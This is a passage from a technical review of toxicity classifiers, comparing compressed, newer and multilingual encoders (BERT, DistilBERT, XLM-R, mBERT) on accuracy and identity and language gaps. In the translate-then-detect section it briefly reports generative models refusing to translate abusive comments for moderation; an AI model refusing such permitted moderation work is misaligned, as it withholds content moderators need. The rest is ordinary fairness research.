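Compression studies offer better control because they start from one encoder and make it smaller. They use four main methods. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs or internal vectors of a larger "teacher". Pruning removes weights or whole attention heads. Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits, usually as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers. Vocabulary transfer replaces the encoder's general vocabulary with a potentially smaller one fitted to the dataset.

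Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto (2024), in *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?*, applied 18 variants of these methods to BERT-base. They fine-tuned each on about 269,000 Civil Comments texts, with five seeds, and divided the comments into four subgroups by whether they were toxic or neutral and whether they mentioned any of eight identities. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing subgroup.

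| Model | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy, all comments (%) | Accuracy, worst subgroup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109 | 92.96 | 52.2 |
| DistilBERT | 67 | 92.90 | 50.4 |
| BERT-mini (distilled) | 11 | 92.56 | 56.5 |
| BERT-tiny (distilled) | 4 | 92.04 | 54.3 |
| BERT, 20% of attention heads pruned | 104 | 92.80 | 56.6 |
| BERT, quantized after training | 24 | 92.48 | 37.0 |
| BERT, trained with quantization in mind | 24 | 92.50 | 60.2 |

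Eleven of the 18 variants beat BERT-base on the worst subgroup, including BERT-tiny with 4 million parameters. Gee and colleagues suggest that BERT-base easily overfits Civil Comments by memorising features of the training comments that don't carry over to new ones, and that a smaller network has less capacity to do this. On their two other datasets, one about logical inference and one about US Supreme Court opinions, smaller models generally did worse on the worst subgroup, so compression is unlikely to help in general.

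At least part of the compressed models' gain on Civil Comments may come from scoring comments slightly higher for toxicity, and so flagging more of them. The worst subgroup must be a toxic one, because neutral comments that mention an identity make up a third of the test set, and a classifier that got half of them wrong could not be right on 93 percent of all comments. Accuracy on toxic comments is the true positive rate, which rises when a classifier flags more comments. BERT-mini made about 535 more errors than BERT-base on the 133,782 test comments, even though it caught at least 257 more toxic comments in the worst subgroup. Unless it did worse on the other toxic subgroup, it must have wrongly flagged some 800 more harmless comments. Lowering BERT-base's threshold might therefore produce a similar gain.

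The measure also leaves out the most important harm to harmless speech about identities, which is being wrongly flagged as toxic. If a classifier wrongly flagged 20 percent of the neutral comments mentioning Muslims, gay people or women, its worst result would still be on a subgroup of toxic comments.

The two quantized models have the same number of parameters and almost exactly the same accuracy, yet they differ by 23 points on the worst subgroup. Only one of them could adjust to the lower precision during training. A gap that large is very unlikely to be seed noise.

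### Distillation and bias

DistilBERT is the compressed encoder that developers are most likely to meet, and the evidence on it points in several directions. It came out best for religion on HateXplain in the comparison by Baldini and colleagues, on the dataset where seeds could account for the whole spread between models. On the worst subgroup of Civil Comments it was 1.8 points below BERT. Ramesh and colleagues found a clearer drop on the Jigsaw data:

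| Model | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.918 | 0.934 | 0.975 |
| DistilBERT | 0.878 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| MiniLM (12 layers, distilled) | 0.917 | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| BERT-base, 90% of weights pruned | 0.915 | 0.932 | 0.973 |
| BERT-base, quantized | 0.917 | 0.933 | 0.974 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.920 | 0.947 | 0.971 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 0.901 | 0.921 | 0.971 |

DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa had lower subgroup AUC and BPSN AUC than BERT and RoBERTa, but almost the same BNSP AUC. They were worse at telling abuse from harmless comments within a group and more likely to score harmless mentions of an identity too high, but they ranked abuse of a group above ordinary comments nearly as well. Pruning and quantization changed almost nothing. MiniLM, which was distilled by a different method, had a higher BPSN AUC than BERT.

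Ramesh and colleagues interpret the overall trend as harm from compression. The table supports this for DistilBERT-style distillation, but much less for compression in general. The figures are single values without a spread across seeds, so a difference of 0.001 or 0.002 means nothing. The drop of 0.042 from BERT to DistilBERT is harder to dismiss, and the similar drop for DistilRoBERTa makes it more credible.

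Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models for sentiment and tested them on pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in African-American English and one in Standard American English. BERT labeled the two sentences differently in 327 pairs and DistilBERT in 402, but RoBERTa (343) and DistilRoBERTa (346) were nearly equal. Because the test measures sentiment, it is only indirect evidence on toxicity.

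DistilBERT learns from BERT during pretraining, and a developer then fine-tunes it on human labels. In *Lost in Distillation*, Chvasta, Lees and colleagues (2022) at Google's Jigsaw instead distilled BERT after fine-tuning it. They fine-tuned BERT on Civil Comments, used it to label a large set of unlabelled comments, and trained small student models on the result. Most of the students were convolutional networks (CNNs), an older and faster design, with 8 million parameters. They also trained the same CNN on Civil Comments alone, starting from BERT's word vectors but without any labels from BERT.

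| Model | AUC, Civil Comments | AUC, long template sentences | AUC, swapped identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (teacher) | 0.981 | 0.983 | 0.892 |
| CNN, distilled on about 1 million extra comments | 0.970 | 0.916 | 0.754 |
| CNN, distilled on 20 million extra comments | 0.971 | 0.943 | 0.791 |
| Small BERT, distilled on 20 million extra comments | 0.958 | 0.913 | 0.760 |
| CNN, not distilled | 0.965 | 0.923 | 0.774 |

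The template test puts identity words into toxic and harmless sentences padded with random text. The last column uses a set of phrases, each repeated with 23 identity terms. The CNN students are within about 0.01 of BERT on ordinary comments but at least 0.10 behind on the phrases with varied identity terms. A team that looked only at the first column would conclude that the students match BERT with far less compute.

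Chvasta and colleagues attribute this gap to distillation, but their control suggests another cause. The CNN that never saw BERT's labels is as far behind as the students. Distillation on 20 million comments made it slightly better on both identity tests, and distillation on the smaller dataset made it slightly worse. The small networks seem to lack BERT's capacity or its pretrained layers, and training them on BERT's labels doesn't make up for that. The ranking on the swapped phrases also depends on the metric. By the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on the highest-scoring texts, BERT scored 0.321 and every smaller model scored slightly higher.

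Jigsaw's larger in-house models showed the same pattern, although their training data included examples meant to reduce identity bias. The student scored slightly higher than its teacher on Civil Comments (0.974 against 0.969) but lower on the swapped phrases (0.854 against 0.954). The teacher gave the harmless sentence "I do not know many blacks" a toxicity score of 0.16, and the student gave it 0.61. Chvasta and colleagues think the students rely more on individual words.

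The best-known result in favour of compression comes from text generation. Xu and Hu (2022), in *Can Model Compression Improve NLP Fairness?*, found that distilling GPT-2 consistently made the text it generated less toxic and less biased. Like Gee and colleagues, they explain this by saying that compression acts as regularization, which limits overfitting. But generating less toxic text and judging other people's comments fairly are separate abilities, and there is no strong reason to expect a change that improves one to improve the other.

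*Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing* (2022) explains why findings on distillation and bias conflict. Xu and Hu relied partly on models that others had already distilled, did not vary the student's width or initial weights, and did not account for randomness in training. Studies that found more bias after distillation had similar weaknesses, since they used off-the-shelf models or looked at only one kind of bias. The same criticism applies to most of the results in this section. DistilBERT is one student with one set of weights, so its poor score is weak evidence about distillation in general.

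The results give developers a reason to check DistilBERT's false positives on harmless mentions of identities before using it in place of BERT, but they don't justify a rule against small encoders.

### The same encoder in different studies

It is tempting to fill the holes in one comparison with numbers from another. DistilBERT shows why that fails. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, fine-tuned it on 160,000 Civil Comments texts for two epochs and got an overall AUC of 0.940, with 5.35 percent of the test comments misclassified. The BPSN AUCs for eight identities were:

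| Black | White | Gay or lesbian | Muslim | Jewish | Male | Female | Christian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.764 | 0.780 | 0.801 | 0.823 | 0.850 | 0.865 | 0.880 | 0.912 |

They average 0.83, while Ramesh and colleagues report 0.892 for the same encoder on comments from the same source. This gap of about 0.06 is larger than the gap between BERT and DistilBERT in the earlier study. Differences in the amount of training data, the number of epochs, the choice of identities and how they are combined could all contribute.

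Surana's results also show that an aggregate can hide large differences between groups. The classifier's error rate was 20 points higher on comments that mention white people than on comments that mention no identity, and 4 points higher on comments that mention Christians. These rates come from small samples (276 comments for white people, 83 for Jewish people), and the intervals around them reflect the choice of test comments but not the choice of seed.

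Two studies of BERT fine-tuned on Civil Comments measure group gaps differently. Baldini and colleagues report an equalized odds gap of 0.18 between comments that mention religion and those that don't. Wang and colleagues compare Christians, Muslims and Jews with one another and add up each group's distance from the average. By that sum, the disparity was 30.9 points in missed toxic comments and 5.8 points in false positives. The two studies' figures can't be converted into each other, so an encoder can only be compared with another from the same study.

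### Newer encoders

RoBERTa, ModernBERT and DeBERTa-v3 tend to beat BERT in F1. The clearest recent comparison is in *ToxiGAN*, a study of machine-written training data that also gives results without it. Its classifiers were trained on half of the available training set to sort tweets into racism, sexism or neither. Macro F1, averaged over five runs, was 74.8 for BERT, 76.9 for RoBERTa, 77.8 for ModernBERT and 78.6 for DeBERTa-v3.

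*ToxiGAN* doesn't report the spread of these averages. If the standard deviation over seeds is about one point, two five-run averages must differ by about 1.2 points to exceed seed noise. On that assumption, BERT is clearly behind the other three, while ModernBERT can't be distinguished from RoBERTa or DeBERTa-v3. The test set has only about 1,600 tweets, which adds a margin of error of around two points to each score, although some of that error cancels in comparisons because all four encoders are tested on the same tweets.

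Doubling the labelled data helped about as much as switching from RoBERTa to ModernBERT. RoBERTa trained on all the labels scored 77.9, level with ModernBERT trained on half of them. A developer who already has a RoBERTa classifier might do better to collect more labelled comments than to change encoders, and the extra data may also narrow the group gaps.

The same study also compared BERT and RoBERTa on three other datasets. RoBERTa scored 3.8 points higher on Discord chat messages, 2.8 higher on HateXplain and 0.6 lower on Reddit comments. The HateXplain task was a hard one with five classes, and it grouped posts that were offensive but not hateful with the normal ones, whereas Baldini and colleagues grouped them with the hateful ones. The HateXplain scores of 41.6 for BERT and 44.4 for RoBERTa therefore can't be compared with the accuracies that Baldini and colleagues report.

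*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) fine-tuned ModernBERT on comments with seven toxicity labels and compared the plain classifier with a version that has to pass its decisions through a layer of concepts that people can inspect. The plain classifier scored higher on every metric reported, with a moderate difference on the main toxicity label. One of the seven labels, "identity attack", marks a kind of abuse and not harmless comments that mention an identity, so a score on that label doesn't measure a gap between groups.

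Nobody seems to have published group gaps for a toxicity classifier built on ModernBERT or DeBERTa-v3. *ToxiGAN* leaves fairness across dialects and protected attributes for later work. *When to Invoke* comes closest. It measures the fairness of a DeBERTa classifier, but it describes the encoder only as the standard Hugging Face implementation, without a version number. Recent fairness research has mostly used older encoders, such as BERT and RoBERTa (Wang and colleagues, 2025) and DistilBERT (Surana, 2026).

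The older DeBERTa results can't stand in for missing results on version 3. The large model whose gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.30 is the original DeBERTa, and version 3 is a different network with different pretraining. A difference of a point or two in macro F1 doesn't predict the group gaps either, because performance and gaps have been only loosely related in every comparison so far. Anyone who wants to move from RoBERTa to one of the newer encoders for better performance will have to measure the group gaps on their own data.

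### The differences against the seed spread

The table below lists the main comparisons. For studies that report several runs, the last column gives a judgement of whether the difference is larger than different random seeds alone would be likely to produce. For studies that report averages without a spread, the F1 judgement assumes a standard deviation of one point.

| Encoders | Dataset | Performance | Group result | Runs per encoder | Larger than the seed spread? | Source |
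|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 models, ALBERT to DeBERTa-large | Civil Comments | accuracy about 95% for all | equalized odds gaps span 0.10 | 11 | performance no; gap yes, for the extremes | Baldini and colleagues |
| The same 14 | HateXplain | accuracies span 4 to 5 points | equalized odds gaps span 0.15 | 11 | performance yes, for the extremes; gap no | Baldini and colleagues |
| DeBERTa-large against itself | HateXplain | balanced accuracy 0.79 to 0.80 | equalized odds gap 0.11 to 0.30 | 11 | this is the seed spread | Baldini and colleagues |
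| BERT / DistilBERT | Civil Comments | accuracy 93.0 / 92.9 | worst subgroup 52.2 / 50.4 | 5 | performance no; group result unclear | Gee and colleagues |
| BERT quantized after / during training | Civil Comments | accuracy 92.5 / 92.5 | worst subgroup 37.0 / 60.2 | 5 | performance no; group result almost certainly | Gee and colleagues |
| BERT / DistilBERT | Jigsaw | subgroup AUC 0.918 / 0.878 | BPSN AUC 0.934 / 0.892 | no spread given | unknown | Ramesh and colleagues |
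| BERT / RoBERTa | Jigsaw | subgroup AUC 0.918 / 0.920 | BPSN AUC 0.934 / 0.947 | no spread given | unknown | Ramesh and colleagues |
| BERT / RoBERTa | tweets, 3 classes | macro F1 74.8 / 76.9 | not measured | 5 | probably | *ToxiGAN* |
| RoBERTa / ModernBERT | tweets, 3 classes | macro F1 76.9 / 77.8 | not measured | 5 | no | *ToxiGAN* |
| ModernBERT / DeBERTa-v3 | tweets, 3 classes | macro F1 77.8 / 78.6 | not measured | 5 | no | *ToxiGAN* |

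## Multilingual encoders and gaps between languages

Nearly all the comparisons so far used English comments. A platform that also hosts Spanish, Polish and Hindi comments can fine-tune a separate encoder for each language, where one exists, or a single multilingual encoder for all of them. A single encoder takes less work to maintain, and it can classify comments in languages that have no labelled comments. But it can also work much better in one language than in another, so auditors have to check for gaps between languages as well as between identity groups.

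### One vocabulary for many languages

mBERT and XLM-R each use one large vocabulary for all their languages. XLM-R's is the larger, with 250,000 entries. mBERT has 172 million parameters in total, and BERT-base has about 87 million outside its vocabulary, so the remaining 85 million in mBERT would make about 110,000 vectors of 768 numbers.

A vocabulary shared across languages lets a classifier learn from labelled comments in one language and classify comments in another. The word "idiot" is spelled the same in English and French, so what the classifier learns about it from English comments carries over directly to French. For words spelled differently, this learning carries over only if pretraining has given the translations similar vectors. Testing in a language with no labelled training comments is called zero-shot transfer.

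The amount of pretraining text differs enormously between languages. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a Meta study of toxicity detection in 17 languages, uses FineWeb2, a large collection of web pages, to estimate how much text each language has. FineWeb2 contains 428 million documents in German, 21 million in Hindi, 2.8 million in Telugu and 280,000 in Amharic. XLM-R was pretrained on a different selection from the same source, the Common Crawl web archive. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) reports that results remain uneven across scripts, dialects and languages with little pretraining text. Misspellings and mixed scripts also cause tokenizers to split words into unhelpful pieces.

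### Two kinds of gap

An identity gap compares groups within one language $l$. A language gap compares two languages $l$ and $m$. For false positives, with $g$ for the group and $c$ for its comparison set, they are

$$\Delta_{l,g} = FPR_{l,g} - FPR_{l,c}, \qquad \Gamma_{l,m} = FPR_l - FPR_m.$$

A classifier can have no identity gaps within any language and still wrongly flag 20 percent of harmless Hindi comments but only 5 percent of harmless French ones. Language gaps are harder to interpret than identity gaps, because test comments in different languages usually come from different datasets with different labelling rules.

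Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model and Evaluation*, propose a framework with four measures. The first adds up how far each group's false positive rate lies from the overall rate in its language:

$$MED_l = \sum_{d} \left|FPR_{l,d} - FPR_l\right|.$$

With two groups, such as men and women, the overall rate lies between the two group rates, so the sum equals the absolute gap between them. The second measure does the same calculation after pooling the test texts of all languages. The third measures language gaps by adding up how far each language's macro F1 lies from the average over languages. The last measures whether a method that reduces one gap, say for gender, widens the gaps for other attributes. As printed, its formula counts only the gaps that shrank, which is presumably an error, since the reported values are positive.

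Pooling tweets across languages can hide a gap between groups. In one of the experiments, a method for reducing gender bias brought the pooled gap down to 0.003, but the gap in English alone, which supplied 78 percent of the tweets, was 0.062. This can happen if one group writes more of its tweets in a language where the classifier rarely flags anything. An audit should therefore report the gap for each language separately.

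The third measure is more useful. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT on hate speech tweets in five languages, using either a separate classifier for each language or one classifier for all of them. The single classifier's macro F1 was 85.1 in English, 71.6 in Spanish, 65.2 in Italian, 64.4 in Polish and 54.8 in Portuguese. The published gap of 0.081 is the average distance of these scores from their mean, although the formula describes a sum. The same calculation gives 0.065 for the separate classifiers. Merging the languages therefore widened the gap, mainly because Portuguese fell from 65.5 to 54.8. The size of that drop is uncertain because Portuguese had only about 1,300 training tweets and each result comes from one seed.

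It is unclear whether merging also narrows identity gaps, as Lin and colleagues conclude. In each of the five languages, their tables list the same gap for age as for gender for the merged classifier, so at least one table is very likely wrong.

### mBERT against XLM-R

XLM-R can perform much worse than mBERT when fine-tuned on few labelled examples, even though it was pretrained on far more text.

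Zia, Castro and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse*, studied Mastodon, a social network made up of independently run servers. Volunteers moderate most servers and can label only a few posts, so the researchers trained a separate classifier for each of 50 servers on just 128 posts. They trained each one for two epochs, in batches of 16 and at a learning rate of 0.00005. mBERT's average macro F1 for detecting harmful posts was 0.63, 14.5 percent higher than XLM-R base's (about 0.55) and 8.6 percent higher than a distilled mBERT's (about 0.58).

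An F1 of 0.55 is close to failure here, because only 7.5 percent of the posts were harmful and a classifier that never flags anything would score about 0.48. A typical training set contained about ten harmful posts. The labels came from Jigsaw's Perspective rather than from human annotators. Although the posts covered 17 languages, 75 percent were in English and 18 percent in German, so the study provides little evidence about smaller languages. Flipping a quarter of the training labels lowered mBERT's F1 by 13 percent, about as much as switching to XLM-R would have.

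Tita and Zubiaga (2021), in *Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection using Transformer Models*, tested transfer from English to French. They froze both encoders and trained only a head with two linear layers. After removing duplicates, they had 1,374 English texts, a quarter of them held out for validation, and 1,174 French texts for testing. They also tested transfer from French to English and each language on its own. The scores are macro F1.

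| Training and test language | Epochs and learning rate | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 5 epochs, 0.0001 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| English to French | 10 epochs, 0.0003 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| English to French | 15 epochs, 0.00005 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| French to English | best variant | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| English to English | best variant | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| French to French | best variant | 0.66 | 0.32 |

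mBERT won four of the six comparisons. XLM-R won from French to English and from English to French with the longest training and the lowest learning rate. Neither win is convincing. In the French-to-English comparison, XLM-R did better after training on the wrong language than after training on English itself, which makes little sense unless some of the runs failed. Its score of 0.32 on French is about what a classifier gets by giving every text the same label. The learning rate and the number of epochs also changed together, and the table gives single scores with no spread over seeds.

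Comparing two studies points to another possible advantage of XLM-R over mBERT. In *Multilingual HateCheck*, Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned XLM-T, a version of XLM-R with extra pretraining on 198 million tweets. They chose it because it had beaten plain XLM-R in their early tests. It reached a macro F1 of 84.7 on Spanish tweets. The mBERT classifier that Lin and colleagues trained only on Spanish scored 69.5 on tweets from the same original collection, and the two sets are almost the same size (4,950 and 4,831 tweets). But XLM-T also learned from about 11,000 Italian and Portuguese tweets, and the two teams split the data differently. The 15-point difference suggests that an XLM-R model can do much better than mBERT with a few thousand labelled tweets, though it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from XLM-R itself.

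### Why the order changes

A likely reason for the reversals is that XLM-R, unlike mBERT, was pretrained without next-sentence prediction, so the vector passed to the classification head starts out as a poor summary of the text. The same problem probably held back the frozen BERTweet, since a frozen encoder can't correct it. The Mastodon classifiers had only 16 updates (two passes over eight batches) to correct it.

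With thousands of labelled comments, fine-tuning can turn XLM-R's vector into a good summary, and its larger pretraining collection can then help. Neither study tested this directly. Zia and colleagues compared the encoders on up to 128 posts, and mBERT led throughout. A direct test would fine-tune both encoders on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 comments, with a separate learning-rate search at each size.

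The learning rate matters for a related reason. When the encoder is frozen, the rate controls only how fast the new head learns. Between the first two settings in the table, tripling the rate and doubling the epochs lowered XLM-R's score by 12 points but left mBERT's unchanged. In ordinary fine-tuning, a rate that is too low also leaves the classification vector nearly unchanged after a few updates. The best rate therefore depends on both the encoder and the number of updates. For mBERT, the choice of layers also matters, since the middle ones worked best when Masud and colleagues trained only one layer.

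A developer with about a hundred labelled posts has some reason to start with mBERT. One with several thousand should test both models, along with a monolingual or regional encoder if one exists. In the Urdu study described earlier, the regional encoder MuRIL performed best.

### Five languages and a BERT that looked fair

Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech*, provided the data for the experiments by Lin and colleagues. They combined existing hate speech datasets into one corpus with two labels, hateful or not:

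| Language | Tweets | Authors | Share hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83,077 | 64,067 | 37.0% |
| Polish | 10,919 | 86 | 8.9% |
| Italian | 5,671 | 3,810 | 19.5% |
| Spanish | 4,831 | 4,600 | 39.7% |
| Portuguese | 1,852 | 600 | 20.5% |

Huang and colleagues grouped tweet authors by age, gender, race and country. They used Face++ software to estimate age, gender and race from each author's profile photo, and took the country from the author's stated location. They deliberately did not use the tweets for this. If they had inferred race from a tweet's wording, any difference in how a classifier treats the groups could have come from the same wording. They then reduced each attribute to two groups, such as white and non-white or younger and older than the median.

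Three crowd workers checked 50 authors per language, and Face++ agreed with their majority on 94 percent of genders, 88 percent of races and 83 percent of ages. Random errors in the Face++ estimates mix the groups together and tend to make a real gap look smaller. The Polish tweets come from only 86 authors, so a gap between older and younger Polish authors may just reflect the habits of a few people.

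Huang and colleagues trained four classifiers per language. One was BERT (English BERT for English, mBERT for the other four languages) with a single linear layer on top, trained for four epochs with batches of 32, a learning rate of 0.00002 and a 10 percent warm-up. Before training, they repeated random examples of the rarer class until the classes were balanced, and cut tweets at 40 tokens. These are ordinary settings, but BERT's AUC on English was only 0.581, against 0.938 for a recurrent neural network, an older design that reads a text word by word. On the other four languages, BERT's AUC was between 0.474 and 0.524, which is about chance level.

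BERT also had the smallest gaps on most of the datasets, and Huang and colleagues described it as less biased. Lin and colleagues later fine-tuned mBERT on the same English tweets for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.00005. Each gap below is the absolute difference in false positive rate between two groups of authors.

| Classifier, English tweets | AUC | Gap by age | Gap by gender | Gap by race |
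|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Huang and colleagues) | 0.581 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Recurrent network (Huang and colleagues) | 0.938 | 0.118 | 0.055 | 0.063 |
| mBERT (Lin and colleagues) | 0.932 | 0.098 | 0.050 | 0.049 |

Once the encoder had learned the task, its gaps were almost as large as those of the recurrent network. The gaps in the first row are small because a near-chance classifier flags every group's tweets almost at random.

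Huang and colleagues suggest that BERT did badly because its pretraining text, Wikipedia, is so different from tweets. That can't be the main reason, since mBERT was also pretrained on Wikipedia. With about 58,000 training tweets, BERT had more than 7,000 updates to learn, so a fault in the training code or text preparation is more likely. The published description is not detailed enough to identify any such fault.

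The exception was Portuguese, where BERT's gaps were relatively large. Huang and colleagues linked this to BERT's somewhat better performance there, but the Portuguese test set has only about 280 tweets, roughly 57 of them hateful. Dividing these by gender leaves about 25 to 32 hateful tweets per group, so changing one prediction shifts a group's miss rate by three or four percentage points. Lin and colleagues' results confirm that the Portuguese data is noisy, with age gaps ranging from 0.01 to 0.34 depending on the training method.

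Lin and colleagues found the same problem with SentBias, a bias-reduction method they tested. It had the smallest average identity gaps for age, gender and country, but its average AUC was 0.52. They call this "false fairness" and think the method reduced performance so much that the classifier put most texts in the easiest category.

mBERT was not clearly better than older methods on this corpus. Its AUC was higher than that of Huang's best non-BERT classifier only in Spanish (0.785 against 0.761). In the other four languages, a recurrent or convolutional network scored 0.006 to 0.040 higher. Those networks started from pretrained word vectors and cost far less to run.

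### Errors by language and target group

Multilingual HateCheck can be used to look for gaps between the identity groups that texts mention, rather than between groups of authors. It consists of 36,582 short test cases in ten languages, about 70 percent of them hateful. Native speakers wrote the cases by adapting an English test suite rather than translating it literally. Each case belongs to a test of one kind of language, such as threats, slurs, or harmless sentences that name a group. Each language has seven target groups chosen to suit the local culture, so the Hindi cases include lower-caste people.

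Röttger and colleagues trained their XLM-T classifier on labelled tweets in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. They tested it on all ten languages, so the tests on the other seven were zero-shot. The table gives results for seven of the ten languages.

| Language | Labelled training tweets | Macro F1 | Neutral sentences about a group, wrongly flagged | Positive sentences about a group, wrongly flagged |
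|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | no | 71.5 | 20% | 24% |
| Italian | yes | 69.6 | 16% | 19% |
| Portuguese | yes | 68.5 | 43% | 33% |
| French | no | 67.6 | 33% | 44% |
| Polish | no | 66.2 | 11% | 26% |
| Arabic | no | 59.4 | 56% | 52% |
| Hindi | no | 58.1 | 51% | 60% |

A neutral sentence that names a group is about five times as likely to be wrongly flagged in Arabic as in Polish. Labelled data does not explain the gaps between languages well, because the classifier did worse on neutral sentences in Portuguese, which it had trained on, than in French, Mandarin or Polish. Röttger and colleagues suggest that transfer works better between related languages, and that the classifier does well in Mandarin because XLM-R's pretraining text contains more Mandarin than Arabic or Hindi. The Hindi cases are in Latin script, while most Hindi web pages use Devanagari, so part of the Hindi result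 may come from the script.

The false positive rate in Polish is low partly because the classifier is generally less likely to flag Polish text. It missed 49 percent of the Polish sentences that express hate with a slur, compared with 57 percent in Spanish and 23 percent in Portuguese. It flagged too much in Hindi and Arabic and too little in Spanish and Polish. With a single decision threshold for all languages, these differences would carry over into moderation. Setting a threshold for each language would reduce them, but it requires some labelled comments in every language, including those for which the developer chose a multilingual encoder because there were none.

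The classifier did worst on sentences that oppose hate. Some of these denounce hate by referring directly to it, so they contain the same words. The classifier wrongly flagged 90 percent of such sentences in Arabic, 81 percent in French and 68 percent in Italian.

To look for identity gaps, Röttger and colleagues used sentences that are identical except for the group named in them. The macro F1 scores for the three languages with the same seven groups were:

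| Target group | Italian | French | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 72.4 | 66.8 | 74.0 |
| Women | 70.1 | 70.9 | 74.5 |
| Muslims | 69.0 | 66.2 | 68.3 |
| Gay people | 68.2 | 56.4 | 70.3 |
| Black people | 67.7 | 61.5 | 66.7 |
| Trans people | 67.6 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Disabled people | 64.4 | 61.2 | 72.6 |

The classifier performs worst for gay people in French, disabled people in Italian and Black people in Mandarin. A developer who compared identity groups only in Italian would miss the largest gap, 14.5 points between gay people and women in French. The scores don't show whether the classifier missed hate against gay people or flagged harmless sentences about them. The results also don't include the spread over seeds, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

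Differences in test sentences can distort a comparison like this. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) examined generative models used as hate speech classifiers. One of them, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of the non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group. When every group got the same sentences, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Of the 13 original errors, 8 were on slurs that members of the group had reclaimed, which were tested only for some groups. But gaps in missed hate remained after the sentences were matched. Multilingual HateCheck leaves out reclaimed slurs, so its group comparison avoids this problem. Its sentences differ between languages, though, which could still distort its language comparison.

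### Translating first

Instead of using a multilingual classifier, a platform can machine-translate each comment into English and run an English classifier. *Translate, then Detect* compared the two approaches by AUC on ten existing datasets in 17 languages. For the approach without translation, it used classifiers that other developers had already fine-tuned, mostly from BERT-like or XLM-R encoders.

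Translation did better in 13 of the 16 languages where no classifier had trained on data like the test comments, but in only 3 of the 7 where one had. A classifier trained on the right language and kind of text is therefore still usually the better choice, if there is one.

The count of 13 out of 16 somewhat overstates translation's advantage. For each language, the study compared the best combination of translation system and English classifier with the best direct classifier. It tested many more combinations than direct classifiers, so translation had more chances to score high by luck. When the study used a single multilingual DistilBERT as the direct classifier, translation did better in 12 of 16 languages.

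Translation helped most in languages with plenty of web text and good translation systems. It may therefore widen the gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages, as *Translate, then Detect* warns, even if it raises average performance. Some generative models also refuse to translate abusive text, which removes the comments that a moderator needs to see. Further training on translation examples lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B, a small generative model, in every language. It also improved the pipeline's AUC in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly the better-resourced ones.

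The study did not measure identity gaps, but there are reasons to expect translation to affect them. Its main English classifier was toxic-bert, which in Ghimire's example rated a sentence more toxic with "Muslim" than with "Christian". Translating every comment into English would apply that bias to every language. A translation system can also turn a neutral word for a group into a slur, or the reverse. Dan and colleagues point out that translation can introduce or obscure toxic content, and that errors are more likely in dialects and in comments that mix languages.

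### Identity gaps in multilingual and monolingual encoders

A developer choosing between a multilingual encoder such as XLM-R and a monolingual one such as a Dutch BERT would want to know which has smaller identity gaps after the same fine-tuning on the same toxicity data. A limited literature search found no study that makes this comparison for any language.

The closest is about sentiment. Levy, John and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages*, fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-R to classify texts as positive or negative in English, Spanish, Italian, Chinese and Hebrew, with three seeds each. They then filled template sentences such as "Everyone hates ___ women" with different groups. For each template, they took the standard deviation over the groups of the predicted probability that the sentence is positive, and averaged these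 deviations over the templates. If the classifier ignored the group, the result would be zero. For English sentences about women, the scores were:

| Attribute | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.027 | 0.090 |
| Religion | 0.071 | 0.010 |
| Nationality | 0.041 | 0.006 |

In all five languages, XLM-R's predictions varied more than mBERT's between racial groups and much less between religions and nationalities. Neither encoder is fairer in general, even on one task with one metric. The measure can also mislead, because a classifier that gives nearly every sentence a probability close to 0 or 1 will show little variation, whatever it has learned about the groups.

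Levy and colleagues also compared multilingual with monolingual pretraining, with unusually good controls. They pretrained a separate BERT on Wikipedia articles in each of five languages, using the same number of articles for each. They also pretrained one multilingual model on all the articles together and another on a sample no larger than a single language's share, to separate the effect of mixing languages from the effect of more text. They then fine-tuned each model on the same data in a single language. Multilingual pretraining had no consistent effect on the differences between groups, but an mBERT fine-tuned on all five languages tended to show larger differences than one fine-tuned on a single language.

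These results may not carry over to toxicity, where the labels often depend on the group mentioned. They come from BERT-style models pretrained on Wikipedia, and the controlled comparison did not include XLM-R.

Research on single languages usually tests one encoder. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) measured group gaps and the effect of swapping identity words, but only for BERTje, a Dutch BERT. Their work shows why an English test can't simply be translated. They compiled their own list of 85 Dutch group terms because Moroccans are a prominent minority in the Netherlands and Sikhs hardly feature in Dutch hate speech. Dutch adjectives also change form to agree with the noun, so automatic swaps produced ungrammatical sentences, and a classifier might react to the grammar instead of the group.

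A developer could make the missing comparison for Dutch with existing materials. They would fine-tune BERTje and XLM-R on the same labelled Dutch comments, with equal tuning effort and at least five seeds each. They would then test both models on sentences from the Dutch part of Multilingual HateCheck that are grammatical and differ only in the group they name.

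## Checking the result on other datasets

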